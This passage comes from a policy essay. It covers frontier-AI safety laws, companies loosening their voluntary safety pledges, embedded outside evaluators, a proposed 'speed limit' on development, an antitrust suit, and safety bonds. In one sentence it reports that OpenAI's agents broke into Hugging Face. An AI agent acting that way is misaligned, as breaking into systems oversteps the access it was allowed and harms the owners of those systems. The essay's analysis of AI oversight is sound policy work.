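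| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | The company decides, within ten subjects | Annual audit by a firm the company hires | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | The law requires risk reduction; a code fills in the details | The Commission can evaluate models | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. OpenAI has backed the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Three similar laws can be easier for a company to comply with than many different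 ones, especially when the company writes most of the rules itself.

### Would companies promise less?

Once a state can sue a company for departing from its framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it. The vanished climate targets suggest this danger is real. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet their legal duties, which may let them retain more ambitious promises outside those documents. Williams and Freund mention Anthropic's version, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

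It is unclear whether this separation would hold up in court. California defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. An attorney general could argue that the policy counts as a framework too, whatever the company calls it.

SB 53 was probably not the main cause of Anthropic's decision to withdraw its pause pledge, although the timing looks suspicious because the law had taken effect less than two months earlier. Karnofsky had begun arguing for the rewrite in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the bill, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also loosened their policies before then. Even if the law had covered the old pledge, Anthropic could have withdrawn it legally, since it published its reasons at once.

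The law may have more effect on how precisely companies write their commitments. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring a required safeguard, OpenAI answered that the clause was ambiguous. An attorney general could more easily prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one, so if the ambiguity defense succeeds, lawyers will have good reason to prefer vague clauses.

Legislators could make commitments harder to abandon by requiring every developer to make certain ones. Procedural rules would last longer than technical standards, which would soon go out of date. For example, a law could require developers to wait 90 days before loosening a commitment, unless a regulator approves the change. This would directly limit amendments, which the state laws barely address. The regulator would still need enough experts to tell a sensible correction from an attempt to back out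 of the commitment.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a different kind of check, letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his explanation that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball sensibly concludes that a long report is not necessarily complete.

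An evaluator with this access can see evidence while a decision is still open, whereas an annual auditor mostly reviews past decisions. Evaluators could compare what executives tell the public with what researchers tell one another, and see whether a company runs fewer tests once a result becomes inconvenient. They would also be better placed to tell when a pledge's condition has been met, which outsiders often cannot see.

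Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own and has begun working with them. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can presumably also end the arrangement. It can also weaken the check without dismissing anyone, by refusing evaluators' requests or, as Anthropic did with METR's review, by removing evidence from what they publish.

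Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR values its access and may soften its criticism if it expects to lose that access. Evaluators would be more independent if they served fixed terms and could report a serious problem directly to a regulator, as the nuclear industry's institute did. A law could also require the company to tell the regulator whenever it dismissed an evaluator, and let the evaluator publish a reply.

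Anthropic has argued that broader outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help such organizations form by committing to work with them. That seems right, though organizations that depend on a few AI companies for access would need to get their money elsewhere. Evaluators also can only tell people that a company should stop, so somebody else needs the power to stop it.

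### Slowing down together

A company may resist even a well-enforced duty to pause if it expects competitors to keep developing. In the game between two developers, both could be relied on to pause only if each would lose more by breaking its pledge than it would gain by getting ahead. Matching promises could meet this condition if the companies could verify one another's conduct and impose a large enough penalty for breaking them.

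On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt. Starting with the tools is reasonable, because a joint slowdown is hard to sustain if nobody can tell who is training what.

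Amodei went further six weeks later and wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. According to Ball, Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei still considered the 2023 call for a pause premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. He wanted embedded evaluators, and he wanted democratic governments and companies to govern the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

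Other leaders quickly joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favorably, and Axios also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Such agreement among competitors is unusual, but none of them had to slow down to express support. The climate study is a reason to be wary of praise given when a company makes an announcement.

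In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would turn the call into rules for every frontier developer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. The most specific proposal is a speed limit, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company could build each new model in 90 days with its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days. The effect would be smaller if researchers made good progress with older models during the wait.

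A fixed wait is easier to check than a promise to stop when the risk is too high, since an evaluator mostly has to find out when staff began using the model. It also delays each American company by about the same amount, so none has to fall behind another to comply. But its length does not depend on how dangerous the model is, so ninety days might be far too long for one model and far too short for another.

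Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. His suspicion is fair, because a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. The November outline partly addresses this concern by giving the government power over Anthropic as well. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies shape rules to suit themselves. A speed limit on the leaders alone would help smaller competitors more than it hurt them, but requiring costly tests and audits of everyone could have the effect Sacks describes.

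Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for the speed limit because the right wait for each model depends on how hard the safety problems are. If those problems take years to solve, three months per model will not be enough.

Legislation may also take too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. An American law would not slow Chinese developers either. The White House and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help after an accident but would not by itself let either country check the other's training runs.

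Williams and Freund had argued in March that if Anthropic's real problem was collective action, it should campaign harder for strong regulation. Amodei's two essays partly do this, but they leave open whether Anthropic would accept a binding rule as legislators passed it, including parts it did not like.

### The antitrust suit

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers then get less or pay more. On September 18, 2026, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Executives' support for the same idea does not by itself prove an agreement, and the companies can argue that each still decides its own pace. But the suit gives their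 lawyers a reason to discourage more detailed promises.

The same problem limited Responsible Care. King and Lenox explain that antitrust rules often restrict how companies can penalize one another for breaking a collective agreement. AI developers could publish a loose, nonbinding statement of support at little legal risk. A contract that fined any developer for training too early would bind them much more firmly, but it would also look much more like a cartel.

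Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because an exemption could also protect talks about prices or customers. Guidance would leave the law unchanged and tell companies in advance which kinds of cooperation officials consider acceptable. That might be enough to let them share test methods or reports of dangerous behavior.

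Antitrust guidance is less likely to be enough for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs can still sue and a court need not accept the regulators' view. A law that orders every developer to wait would largely avoid the antitrust risk, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with each other. A company can also promise on its own to pause if others do, as Anthropic does in part of its current policy. This carries less legal risk than a joint contract, but it depends on each company trusting what the others have published.

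### Putting money at stake

In Schelling's example, a house buyer makes his promise believable by betting $5,000 that he will keep it. An AI company could post a bond in the same way, though no frontier developer seems to have done so and the idea has played little part in the debate. Suppose a company would gain $4 billion by ignoring its pledge. It deposits $5 billion with a trustee, who must give the money to a charity if the company trains past its threshold or removes the pledge without a year's notice. Breaking the pledge or removing it without that notice would then cost the company more than it gained, whereas the state laws mainly penalize breaking it.

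Someone would still need to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold that triggers the bond, and the charity could not do this fairly because it would profit from a violation. The bond would also have to grow with the business. A smaller bond on a short pause would be more practical. If a six-week pause would cost a company $500 million, a $600 million bond would be enough to hold it to the pause.

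A company could also sign a contract with a large customer or an insurer, promising to let an outside evaluator finish testing before it trains a more capable model. The customer or insurer could then sue to enforce the promise. But they could also agree to release the company from it, just as Schelling's seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. The contract would be hardest to escape if the company made it with someone who would lose a lot by releasing the company.
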